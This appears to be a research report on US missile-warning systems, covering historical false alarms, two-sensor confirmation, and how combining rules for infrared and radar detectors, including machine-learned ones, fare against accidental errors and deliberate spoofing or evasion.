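# Two-sensor confirmation, model ensembles and randomization as defenses against exploited blind spots in missile warning

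## Missile warning, detector blind spots and the two ways to exploit them

A missile-warning system is the network of sensors, computers, communication links and crews that a state uses to detect incoming missiles. The United States has run one since the early Cold War. Its satellites carry infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Its large ground radars, in places such as Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, bounce radio waves off the missile once it has climbed above their horizon. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less, so crews have only minutes to judge correctly whether an attack is under way.

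A missile warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. An adversary who had learned where the system fails could also cause either error on purpose, although most writing on the subject treats both as accidents. Machine learning makes this worry more pressing, because learned models tend to fail in ways that an outsider can search for.

### From launch to command center

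The most detailed public account of the US procedure comes from a September 2011 instruction issued by Strategic Command, the military command responsible for US nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) goes through the instruction point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that a newer version may have replaced it. The instruction splits warning into detection, discrimination and notification.

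To detect a missile launch, an infrared satellite has to pick it out from the many other sources of heat on Earth. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites among the things a sensor has to tell apart from a launch. Aircraft afterburners show up too. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States began launching in 1970, also registered forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. If something harmless looks enough like a launch, the software or the operator may send out a report on it.

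The next step is discrimination, in which analysts and software use the launch point, direction of flight and similar characteristics to separate threats from other real events. Satellite launches, test shots into the ocean and short-range rockets in regional wars are real events, but they usually don't threaten the United States. Under the instruction, a missile event is a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, allies or national security interests.

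Notification means sending the result to command centers, by computer link or by voice, with enough detail to answer who, what, when and where. Crews at a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado turn infrared data into event reports. These go to Strategic Command and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command whose commander judges whether North America is under attack. By then, radars may also have detected the missile. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a think-tank primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the US rule that an alert requires at least two different and independent sensor systems. The military term for confirming an event by two kinds of physics, infrared and radar, is dual phenomenology.

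Missile warning crews spend most of their daily work rejecting false alarms. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the Space Force's acquisition arm, reports more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are candidate tracks that crews examine and dismiss, not warnings that reach the president. Together, the two figures imply only about five real events a month. At a ceremony in July 2025, however, a Space Force general cited thousands of launches in two years, as Buckley Space Force Base reported, so the two counts probably use different definitions. On either count, almost all candidate tracks are false alarms.

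### Two errors, two exploits

In this report, a detector is a sensor together with the software or model that decides whether its data show an attack. Whether engineers wrote the rule by hand or a computer learned it from examples, the software usually computes a score s(x) from the data x and raises the alarm if s(x) is at least some threshold t. The inputs for which s(x) equals t form the decision boundary, which separates inputs that raise the alarm from those that don't. A missed attack is a real attack that scores below t, and a false alarm is a harmless event that scores t or higher.

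Lowering t produces fewer missed attacks and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. According to the 2011 instruction, crews can balance the rate of anomalous reports against the ability to do the job, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The United States sets this balance differently for its two warning missions. Theater warning, which protects forces in a region from short-range missiles, puts speed first and accepts more false reports because flight times are short. Strategic warning, which concerns nuclear attack on the homeland, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes considers this requirement unrealistic because real information usually arrives degraded.

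Thresholds control average error rates, but an average doesn't show whether an attacker can predict the errors. Two detectors might each miss one launch in a thousand. The first misses at random, when noise swamps the signal. Knowing this gains an attacker almost nothing, because nobody can choose which launch it will miss. The second catches every ordinary launch but always misses one rare kind. The two score the same on a test, but the second has a blind spot, a kind of input that it reliably gets wrong, and an attacker who can produce that kind of input can count on getting through.

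There are two ways to exploit a blind spot, one for each error. Evasion means shaping a real attack so that the detector misses it, which helps a country carry out a surprise strike. Spoofing means creating signals that make the detector report an attack that is not happening. Its purpose might be to provoke a rash response, to push two other countries toward war, or to produce so many false reports that crews stop believing true ones. Evasion is constrained by the need for a working missile, which has to burn fuel and follow a trajectory that reaches the target. Spoofing doesn't require a missile, but the false signals have to pass for one at every check along the chain.

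A single measure can therefore help against one exploit and hurt against the other. If the alarm requires two detectors to agree, a spoofer has to fool both, while an evader has to fool only one. If either detector alone can raise the alarm, a spoofer has to fool only one and an evader has to fool both. Software that discards false tracks makes spoofing harder, but it might also discard the track of a real missile. Calling a defense "more robust" thus means little without specifying which exploit it protects against.

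### How a learned detector acquires blind spots

A learned classifier is trained on examples that people have labeled, such as "missile" or "not a missile". A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's answers match the labels, without anyone writing a definition of a missile. The trained model can be very accurate on events like those in the training set and still have blind spots.

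The simplest cause of blind spots is that training fixes the decision boundary only where there are examples. Elsewhere, the boundary's position is a by-product of the fitting. Models also learn shortcuts. If nearly all the launches in a training set came from a few known test ranges, the model may rely on location when it should rely on the exhaust signature, and no test on launches from the same ranges would reveal this.

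Blind spots can also arise because small changes to many features add up. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum of n features, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If someone shifts every feature by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), a sum that grows with the number of features. An image has many thousands of pixels, and researchers have long been able to change the outputs of image classifiers with alterations that people do not notice. An attacker has less room to alter a missile track. The Space Force's machine-learning filter for infrared tracks uses dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude, and physics ties many of them together, so an attacker cannot set them one by one. The image results show that accurate models can have blind spots close to ordinary inputs, but not how large those blind spots are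 in missile warning.

Better data would help, but no data exist from a nuclear missile attack on the United States, because no country has ever launched one. Developers have to rely on test flights, space launches, missiles fired in regional wars, and simulations. John Stengel, who directs the Northrop Grumman group that builds the filter, told the defense news outlet C4ISRNET that the company trains it on real-world data and has to add new weapon systems to the training as countries develop them. That is sensible for weapons somebody has already observed, but no training or test set includes a large attack by an adversary trying to stay hidden, so nobody can measure how often a detector would miss one.

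Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an attacker does not need a copy to look for its blind spots. The detection task and the physics of rocket exhaust and radar reflection are known, and a state knows its own missiles better than any foreign observer does. It could train its own classifier for the same task and study where that classifier fails. In experiments on image and malware classifiers, inputs built to fool one model often fool others that the attacker has never examined, which is called transfer. Whether transfer would hold for missile warning is an open question in the public literature. The attacker would also have trouble finding out, since the real detector gives no feedback to outsiders and a trial launch would reveal something new to the defender. A government planning a nuclear first strike presumably wants to be close to certain that the trick will work,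 so some defenses are meant to reduce that certainty without removing the blind spot.

### Machine learning in US missile warning: plans and deployments

How far this applies today depends on how much learned software the warning system contains, and as of late 2026 there is little public information about that. Official statements mostly describe intentions. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), the annual posture statement to the Senate by the head of Strategic Command, promises that the command will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also mentions opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that this adoption had not yet happened. Much of the passage concerns cybersecurity, but it also commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing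 and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include missile warning, though the statement does not specify this.

Secondary accounts go further. Saltini and colleagues report that the posture statement identifies AI as "central" to modernizing nuclear command and control, but the statement's section on AI does not use that word. They write that "we can assume" from official priorities and hints that AI will combine data from many sensors to cut false positives and confirm threats faster. They also think it highly likely that integration is already under way, which may well be right but is an inference. The warning system has long used automated algorithms to characterize threats, and such automation need not involve machine learning.

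Two programs come closer to documented use. One is the filter that Stengel described, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, meant for the infrared satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System. Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter showed it could cut false tracks by 80 percent without losing a real event. At the operational ratio of 1,200 false tracks per real event, that would leave about 240. Sodders doesn't say how many of the tracks in the study were real. If real tracks were as rare as they are in operations, there were only about 80, and zero misses in 80 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4 percent. The developers may well have included many more. Even so, the test covered past events, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had shaped a track to get past the filter.

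The danger of a blind spot also depends on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events that operators have to look at, in which case a blind spot could remove a real missile before anyone had seen it. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a track as doubtful but still show it to a person, so a blind spot would only take up some attention. The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by early 2025, but there is no public confirmation that it did.

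The other program is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the new ground system that processes data from the infrared satellites. On September 23, 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operational use. Its developer, SciTec (2025), announced that the software has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system more sensitive to stealthier threats. Space Operations Command's notice of the same delivery mentions automation and greater accuracy but not AI or machine learning. The clearest public claim that US missile warning uses machine learning therefore comes from a vendor, which does not specify what the models are used to decide.

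FORGE's first job is to provide awareness of theater-level events. Support for the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose work officials call the "no-fail mission", was to come later, by early 2027, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*. In the same piece, officials also describe plans to feed ground-radar data into FORGE and match it with infrared detections.

*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for AI software to fuse satellite imagery, radar feeds and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. The unit wanted results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two, and alerts that could feed automated workflows as well as human analysts. Proposals were due on September 24, 2026. The request is the most recent sign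 that the Pentagon wants such software, but nothing public yet shows a learned model deciding whether the United States is under nuclear attack.

If such models do take on that role, there are four possible defenses against exploited blind spots. Dual phenomenology, the long-standing US practice, confirms an attack with both infrared satellites and ground radar, so a false signal has to fool two types of sensor that rely on different physics. An ensemble averages the outputs of several models or has them vote, in the hope that they do not all fail on the same input. A randomized ensemble picks one of several models at random for each case, so the attacker does not know which one to fool. A moving-target defense replaces the deployed detector over time, so what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date.

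## The US requirement that infrared and radar both confirm an attack

Dual phenomenology is the oldest of these four defenses and the only one with a long public record in missile warning. Declassified memos and a Senate investigation show how it worked during several false alarms. It is harder to establish how binding the practice is and whether it would work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

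### What each sensor measures

An infrared satellite can detect a missile's exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometers away, but only during the first few minutes of flight, while the motor burns. The warning system compares what the satellite records with the signatures of earlier launches.

A radar tracks the object itself, whether or not the motor is burning. The timing of an echo gives the object's distance, and a series of echoes gives its path. A computer can use the path to estimate where the object came from and where it will land. An echo alone doesn't show whether the object is a warhead, an empty rocket stage or a piece of debris.

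The two sensors measure different things, so they tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket plume, but it gives a radar nothing to track. A dead rocket body falling out of orbit returns a strong radar echo but has no burning motor. To fool both sensors, something has to burn like a missile and then fly like one. Few things other than missiles do, but space launches and test shots are among them, so agreement between the sensors confirms that a rocket is in the air but not that it is part of an attack.

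The two kinds of evidence should also arrive in a particular order. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators on that year's false alarms, describes the order expected in a Soviet attack. The satellites would report first, shortly after launch. PAVE PAWS radars, which watch for missiles launched from submarines, would follow within minutes. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a group of radars in the far north, would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. PARCS, a radar in North Dakota, would detect them only near the end of their flight.

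The order in which the sensors report is also a check. In June 1978, a computer error in the PARCS system led the Pentagon to convene an emergency conference call, which ended after seven minutes. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start because PARCS came so late in the sequence. In a real attack, the satellites and the northern radars should have reported first.

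### From the first warning radars to the 2011 instruction

The United States first relied on radar alone for missile warning. The northern radars came into service in the early 1960s and could give about 15 minutes' warning. In October 1960, the radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. People quickly realized the report was false, but they had no working infrared satellites to check it against.

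The Air Force wanted such satellites mainly because they would detect a launch sooner. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, argued that they would let the United States fire its own missiles before Soviet ones landed. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara turned the plan down in August 1962. He found the satellites too costly and thought they duplicated other warning systems (National Security Archive, 2019), though that duplication later became one of the main reasons to have them.

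The satellites entered service in the early 1970s as the Defense Support Program and raised the warning time to between 25 and 30 minutes. According to a briefing paper for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, 50 percent of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, and the new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. Analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas called the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system negligible, and the chance of simultaneous false alarms from two systems measuring "entirely different phenomena" infinitesimal.

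This argument assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. That is a fair assumption for errors caused by sunlight and falling debris, but not if the data from both systems pass through one faulty computer or if somebody deliberately produces both signals. Even then, a Pentagon review panel was less confident than the analysts. In 1970, it thought it possible that no president could be sure of an attack until nuclear detonations had confirmed it.

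By 1980, the practice was well established. Hart and Goldwater called dual phenomenology a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the warning system, and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data. Three decades later, Strategic Command used the same idea to define warning coverage in its 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. As Hayes reports, coverage there means the system's ability to detect launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles by dual phenomenology. The managers of the infrared and radar systems each rate how much of a threat area their sensors cover:

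| Rating | Share of the threat area covered |
|---|---|
| Red | Less than 25 percent |
| Yellow | 25 to 74.9 percent |
| Green | 75 percent or more |

The ratings don't show how much of an area has both kinds of coverage. Suppose infrared and radar each cover exactly 75 percent of an area, so both are rated green. The overlap could be as large as 75 percent, if the gaps coincide, or as small as 75 + 75 − 100 = 50 percent, if the gaps don't overlap at all. In the second case, half the area would be covered by only one type of sensor. The actual gaps are not public.

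The instruction also contains ten measures of warning performance. Officials redacted them before releasing the document, but Hayes believes they cover things like message delays and the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology.

The radars in the 2011 instruction are PARCS and those at Clear, Cape Cod, Beale, Thule (now Pituffik Space Base) and Fylingdales. The last five sites, which range from Alaska to Britain, still form the core of the network in late 2026. The radars also track satellites, and some supply data to missile defenses.

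The infrared side has changed more. The last Defense Support Program satellites were retired in September 2026, leaving most of the work to their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System. The Space Force accepted a new mobile ground system for it in spring 2025, and the FORGE software began processing infrared data for operations in September 2025. These changes affect how quickly and reliably the data arrive, but the satellites still measure heat and the radars echoes.

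### How a report moves toward the president

In 1980, four command posts evaluated warnings together: NORAD in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup center in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The posts held a conference call when the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat.

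The lowest level was the Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers compared their data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. If the commander thought there might be, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered early steps to protect US forces. If the threat persisted, a Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened one for a real warning, though Carter had taken part in a rehearsal in October 1977 (National Security Archive, 2024).

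The commander decides whether a case moves up a level, based partly on what a second sensor reports. Hart and Goldwater don't mention any rule that a second sensor has to report first, but a missing confirmation can still stop a case from going further.

At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

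Odom mentions a second radar, not a satellite. The satellites may well have reported nothing either, but on this account the missing confirmation would have come from another sensor of the same type. That is a weaker check than dual phenomenology, because two radars can make the same mistake. The object turned out to be a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had also reported a track with high confidence, and the track was accurate, but it belonged to another decaying space object. Falling debris was very likely a blind spot for the radars of that time.

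### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences over eighteen months:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |

Routine conferences thus rose from about four a day to about twelve. Each followed either a real detection by a sensor or a change in how the sensors were set up. Over the same eighteen months, there were 147 display conferences on possible threats, four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

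The figures don't show how officers settled each case, so they don't establish that dual phenomenology caused this steep narrowing. Officers may have relied on a second sensor, a known test schedule, or a trajectory that plainly led elsewhere. The figures also provide no evidence about missed attacks, because no attack occurred. Hayes points out that no comparable numbers are public for recent years.

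The four threat assessment conferences tell us more, because the cause of each is on record.

| Date | Cause | Where the error arose | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a falling rocket body for a missile | At the sensor | No second radar confirmed the track, and the impact time passed |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer system | After the sensors | The warning sensors showed no launches |
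| March 15, 1980 | Soviet forces launched submarine missiles in training, and one track seemed to threaten North America | In judging where a real missile would land | The missiles' impact points were in Soviet territory |
| June 3, 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages | After the sensors | Direct data from the sensors showed no launches |

Only the first is the kind of error that dual phenomenology addresses, a single sensor misreading something harmless. In March 1980, the missiles were real, so infrared and radar could both have confirmed them without settling anything. The question was where they were going. The area in which one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The call ended after five minutes, once officers had placed the impacts in Kamchatka,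 in the Soviet far east. (Odom counted two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater counted four.)

The November 1979 and June 1980 alarms both originated in equipment that NORAD used to process and pass on sensor data, not in the sensors themselves. In November, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow appeared on the regular warning displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

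An error of this kind can bypass dual phenomenology. A realistic simulation of an attack can include both infrared launch reports and matching radar tracks, so a computer that processes it as real data would display an attack confirmed by both kinds of sensor, although neither had detected anything. In November, it helped that officers could check the sensors directly.

In the best-known story from these alarms, the same check showed that no attack was under way. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 9, 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the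 Arms Control Association, dates them to June 3, 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

### How direct sensor data exposed the June 1980 error

On June 3, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The command ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

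The cause was a failed chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the chip failed in the equipment that assembled the messages, some of the zeros became twos. The failure was random, both in which numbers changed and in which command post received them.

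Officers recognized the error within minutes because they had a second source. The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data directly to all four command posts, and NORAD sent the other three its own analysis of the same data. Each post could therefore compare two displays, and the false missiles appeared only on the one that came from NORAD. The missile counts also followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post.

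Comparing processed with unprocessed data revealed the fault in this case. Comparing infrared with radar would not have found it if both had reached the Strategic Air Command only through NORAD's messages, because the same faulty link would have carried both. The direct connections were also incomplete. The northern radars sent their data only to NORAD, so the other posts depended on the faulty link for much of their radar evidence about intercontinental missiles.

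Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. Bomber crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, reports that this time officers contained the alarm before it reached a threat assessment conference. Investigators concluded that the chip was the cause. In July, however, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to the sentence.

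As part of the repairs, NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which its own officers previously could not see. The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. These were replaced with instructions to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version under most conditions.

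### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union had its own serious false alarm on September 26, 1983, from satellites alone. Its new infrared warning satellites reported the launch of one intercontinental missile from the United States, and then four more. Soviet ground radars could not yet check the warning, because the missiles would still have been below their horizon. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center south of Moscow, reported a false alarm to his superiors, and the radars never detected anything. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

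Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Both were good reasons, but another officer might have reasoned differently. Requiring radar confirmation would have led to the same conclusion without relying on one person's judgment, though it would have meant waiting some minutes.

The alarm was the reverse of the one at Mount Hebo four years earlier. There, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a missile, and here, a satellite mistook sunlight for a rocket plume. Neither false signal had the properties that would have fooled the other type of sensor. These two cases are the best historical support for dual phenomenology as a defense against accidental errors. (China now has both large warning radars and infrared satellites, but the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, refers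 only to "potential" dual phenomenology practices there.)

### How binding the practice is

Dual phenomenology is certainly a design feature of US missile warning. The United States built both infrared and radar sensors, and Strategic Command measures its coverage by whether both are available.

It is less certain that two-sensor confirmation is a rule for reporting an attack. Saltini and colleagues describe a firm requirement for two independent sensor systems, but their account is secondary. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (Office of the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Matters, 2020) is less firm, stating that two independent sources using different physical principles "help clarify the operational situation" and give an assessment the highest possible credibility. The handbook describes itself as unofficial. It also bases the assessment on both sensor information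 and the NORAD commander's judgment of whether that information is valid, which leaves the commander some discretion.

These public documents don't show that launching nuclear weapons requires dual phenomenology. Around 1980, the Joint Chiefs of Staff added "launch under attack" to their dictionary of military terms, defining it as a launch after warning of a nuclear attack and before the first impact. The definition doesn't specify how many sensors, or which ones, must supply the warning. According to the handbook, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and the president weighs many factors and the advice of senior officials. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, likewise refers to the president's "sole decision-making authority" and adds that a president can always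 choose to wait for more information.

None of these texts stops a president from acting on one sensor. A classified order might, because presidential directives set the requirements for nuclear command and control, and most of their content is secret. But a president could presumably change such an order. President Reagan's now-public directive on nuclear policy comes closest to a restriction. Under it, the United States would not "rely on" launching on warning in an irrevocable manner. It was also meant to leave Soviet planners very unsure of how the United States would respond.

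The practice affects how confident a president could be. Odom wrote after the Mount Hebo alarm that he could have put Brzezinski and Carter on the line instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made". If the second sensor detected nothing, that would be a strong argument for waiting, and advisers would surely make it, but it could not block the president's decision.

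US forces take smaller military steps without waiting for confirmation. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the March 1980 conference began, and in June 1980 its crews started their engines because of a display that no sensor data supported. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and starting an engine is easy to reverse. That is reasonable for an accidental alarm, but it also means that a spoofed signal on one channel could be enough to put US forces on the move, which another country might notice and misread.

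### Error and deception

These documents justify dual phenomenology as a way to avoid errors. Hart and Goldwater wanted a cross-check because many natural phenomena resemble a missile's heat. The 2011 instruction, as Hayes presents it, addresses noise, known satellites and mistaken reports, while the handbook addresses clarity and credibility. None of the three documents presents the practice as a defense against an enemy who has studied the sensors and adapts to them.

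Officials knew that an enemy might interfere with a sensor. In January 1978, Carter seemed unaware of some of the warning satellites' vulnerabilities. Odom (1978), in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit*, connected these vulnerabilities with Soviet research on lasers. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from several sensors to tell real warheads from decoys, which are a form of deception. But damaging a satellite is not the same as feeding it a convincing false signal, and identifying decoys in a real attack is a separate task from recognizing that there is no attack.

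The false alarms are also poor evidence of how the system would cope with deception. The June 1980 error was easy to spot partly because the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Anyone faking an attack would try to keep the numbers consistent, make the detections appear in the expected order and choose a moment when an attack seemed plausible. The direct sensor data would still have exposed a false message from NORAD, but not a false signal that had entered through the sensors.

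The controllers had recognized the bad data quickly, but Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" afterward, while everyone searched for the source. In their report, they asked but did not answer whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. They were thinking of malfunctions, but an enemy could create that situation deliberately by using spoofing to cover a real attack.

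## How the combining rule trades missed attacks against false alarms

A warning system with two detectors needs a rule for when they disagree. An AND rule raises the alarm only if every detector reports an attack, while an OR rule raises it if any one does. Read strictly, dual phenomenology is an AND rule with two detectors, although the NORAD commander's discretion makes the practice looser.

### AND, OR and two out of three

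Suppose that an infrared detector and a radar detector each catch 95 percent of attacks and each mistake 1 percent of harmless events for attacks. These numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are not public. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. We can then multiply their probabilities to find how often both are right and how often both are wrong.

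Under the AND rule, both detectors must catch the attack, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent. A false alarm requires both to mistake the same harmless event for an attack, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent. The OR rule misses an attack only if both detectors miss it, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent, so it catches 99.75 percent of attacks. It avoids a false alarm only if both detectors correctly dismiss a harmless event, with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 percent, so it raises a false alarm on 1.99 percent of harmless events.

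Compared with a single detector, the AND rule cuts false alarms a hundredfold but nearly doubles missed attacks, while the OR rule cuts missed attacks twentyfold but nearly doubles false alarms. When two detectors each give only a yes-or-no verdict, combining them to reduce one type of error always increases the other.

Adding a third detector can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. If the system raises the alarm when at least two of the three report an attack, it catches 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3 percent of attacks and raises false alarms for 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.03 percent of harmless events. In *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) found that three or more sensors together can outperform the most reliable one, even if each sends only its decision.

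The general formula covers all of these rules. If at least k of n detectors have to agree, and each reports an attack with probability p, the alarm sounds with probability

Q = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors out of n. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, uses it for both error rates: p = 0.95 gives the detection rate, and p = 0.01 gives the false-alarm rate. The AND rule is the case k = n, and the OR rule is k = 1. Both extremes get worse in large systems. With ten of these detectors, an AND rule would catch only 60 percent of attacks, and an OR rule would raise a false alarm on almost 10 percent of harmless events.

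US missile warning relies on infrared satellites and radar, so a third vote would probably come from another satellite or another radar. The added sensor would use the same physics as one of the existing sensors and would very likely share some of its errors.

### What changes when an enemy chooses the errors

So far the errors have been accidental. Now suppose an enemy has found a blind spot in the infrared detector and can exploit it in one of two ways. Evasion cuts the detector's chance of catching the attack from 95 to 10 percent. Spoofing makes the detector report a nonexistent attack 90 percent of the time. The enemy cannot affect the radar.

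| Rule | Ordinary attacks caught | Attacks caught under infrared evasion | Ordinary false alarms | False alarms under infrared spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 95% | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| AND | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| OR | 99.75% | 95.5% | 1.99% | 90.1% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 91.2% | 0.03% | 1.8% |

Under the AND rule, spoofing the infrared detector causes a false alarm only if the radar also gives one, which happens for 1 percent of harmless events. The system's false-alarm rate rises ninetyfold, but only to 0.9 percent. Evasion is much more damaging because the system raises no alarm when the infrared detector misses an attack, even if the radar detects it. The system then catches only 9.5 percent of attacks, while the radar alone would catch 95 percent.

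An AND rule makes spoofing harder but evasion easier, and an OR rule does the opposite. Under an OR rule, the radar still catches an attack that evades the detector, but spoofing the detector alone is enough to raise a false alarm.

Any voting rule for two detectors lets either a spoofer or an evader succeed by defeating only one of them. If an alarm takes k votes out of n, a spoofer has to fool k detectors and an evader has to silence n − k + 1. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, whatever the error rates, so with two detectors they add up to three and one of them must be 1. With three detectors and a two-vote threshold, each attack has to defeat two detectors, which is why the rule in the last row of the table performs well against both attacks. This count assumes that each detector has to be defeated separately. If two radars have the same blind spot, an enemy who has found it can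 use it against both, so they count as one detector.

The size of the attack matters too. If the AND rule has an independent 90.25 percent chance of catching each of ten missiles, it is practically certain to catch at least one. If the 9.5 percent chance under a blind spot also applied independently to each missile, the system would still have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. But a trick that exploits a blind spot may either work on the whole salvo or fail on the whole salvo, in which case the chance of catching anything stays at 9.5 percent. A large surprise attack therefore looks more likely to succeed when all the missiles can use the same blind spot than when the system's misses are random.

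### When the detectors err together

The AND rule's very low false-alarm rate depends on independence. If each detector misreads a fraction f of harmless events, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both misread the same event with probability

f² + ρ f (1 − f).

If the two detectors' errors are uncorrelated, the probability that both raise a false alarm on the same event is f², or 0.01 percent in the example, where f is 1 percent. If the errors are completely correlated, the probability is f, and the second detector prevents no false alarms. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, or about 0.11 percent, which is about eleven times the rate with no correlation. At that correlation, once one detector has misread an event, the other has about an 11 percent chance of misreading it too, instead of 1 percent.

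The same formula applies to missed attacks, with 0.05 in place of 0.01. A correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that both detectors miss an attack from 0.25 to about 0.73 percent, so the OR rule misses almost three times as many. The AND rule catches slightly more attacks, 90.7 percent instead of 90.25, because the misses overlap more. Correlation therefore most increases the error each rule is meant to reduce, which is missed attacks for the OR rule and false alarms for the AND rule.

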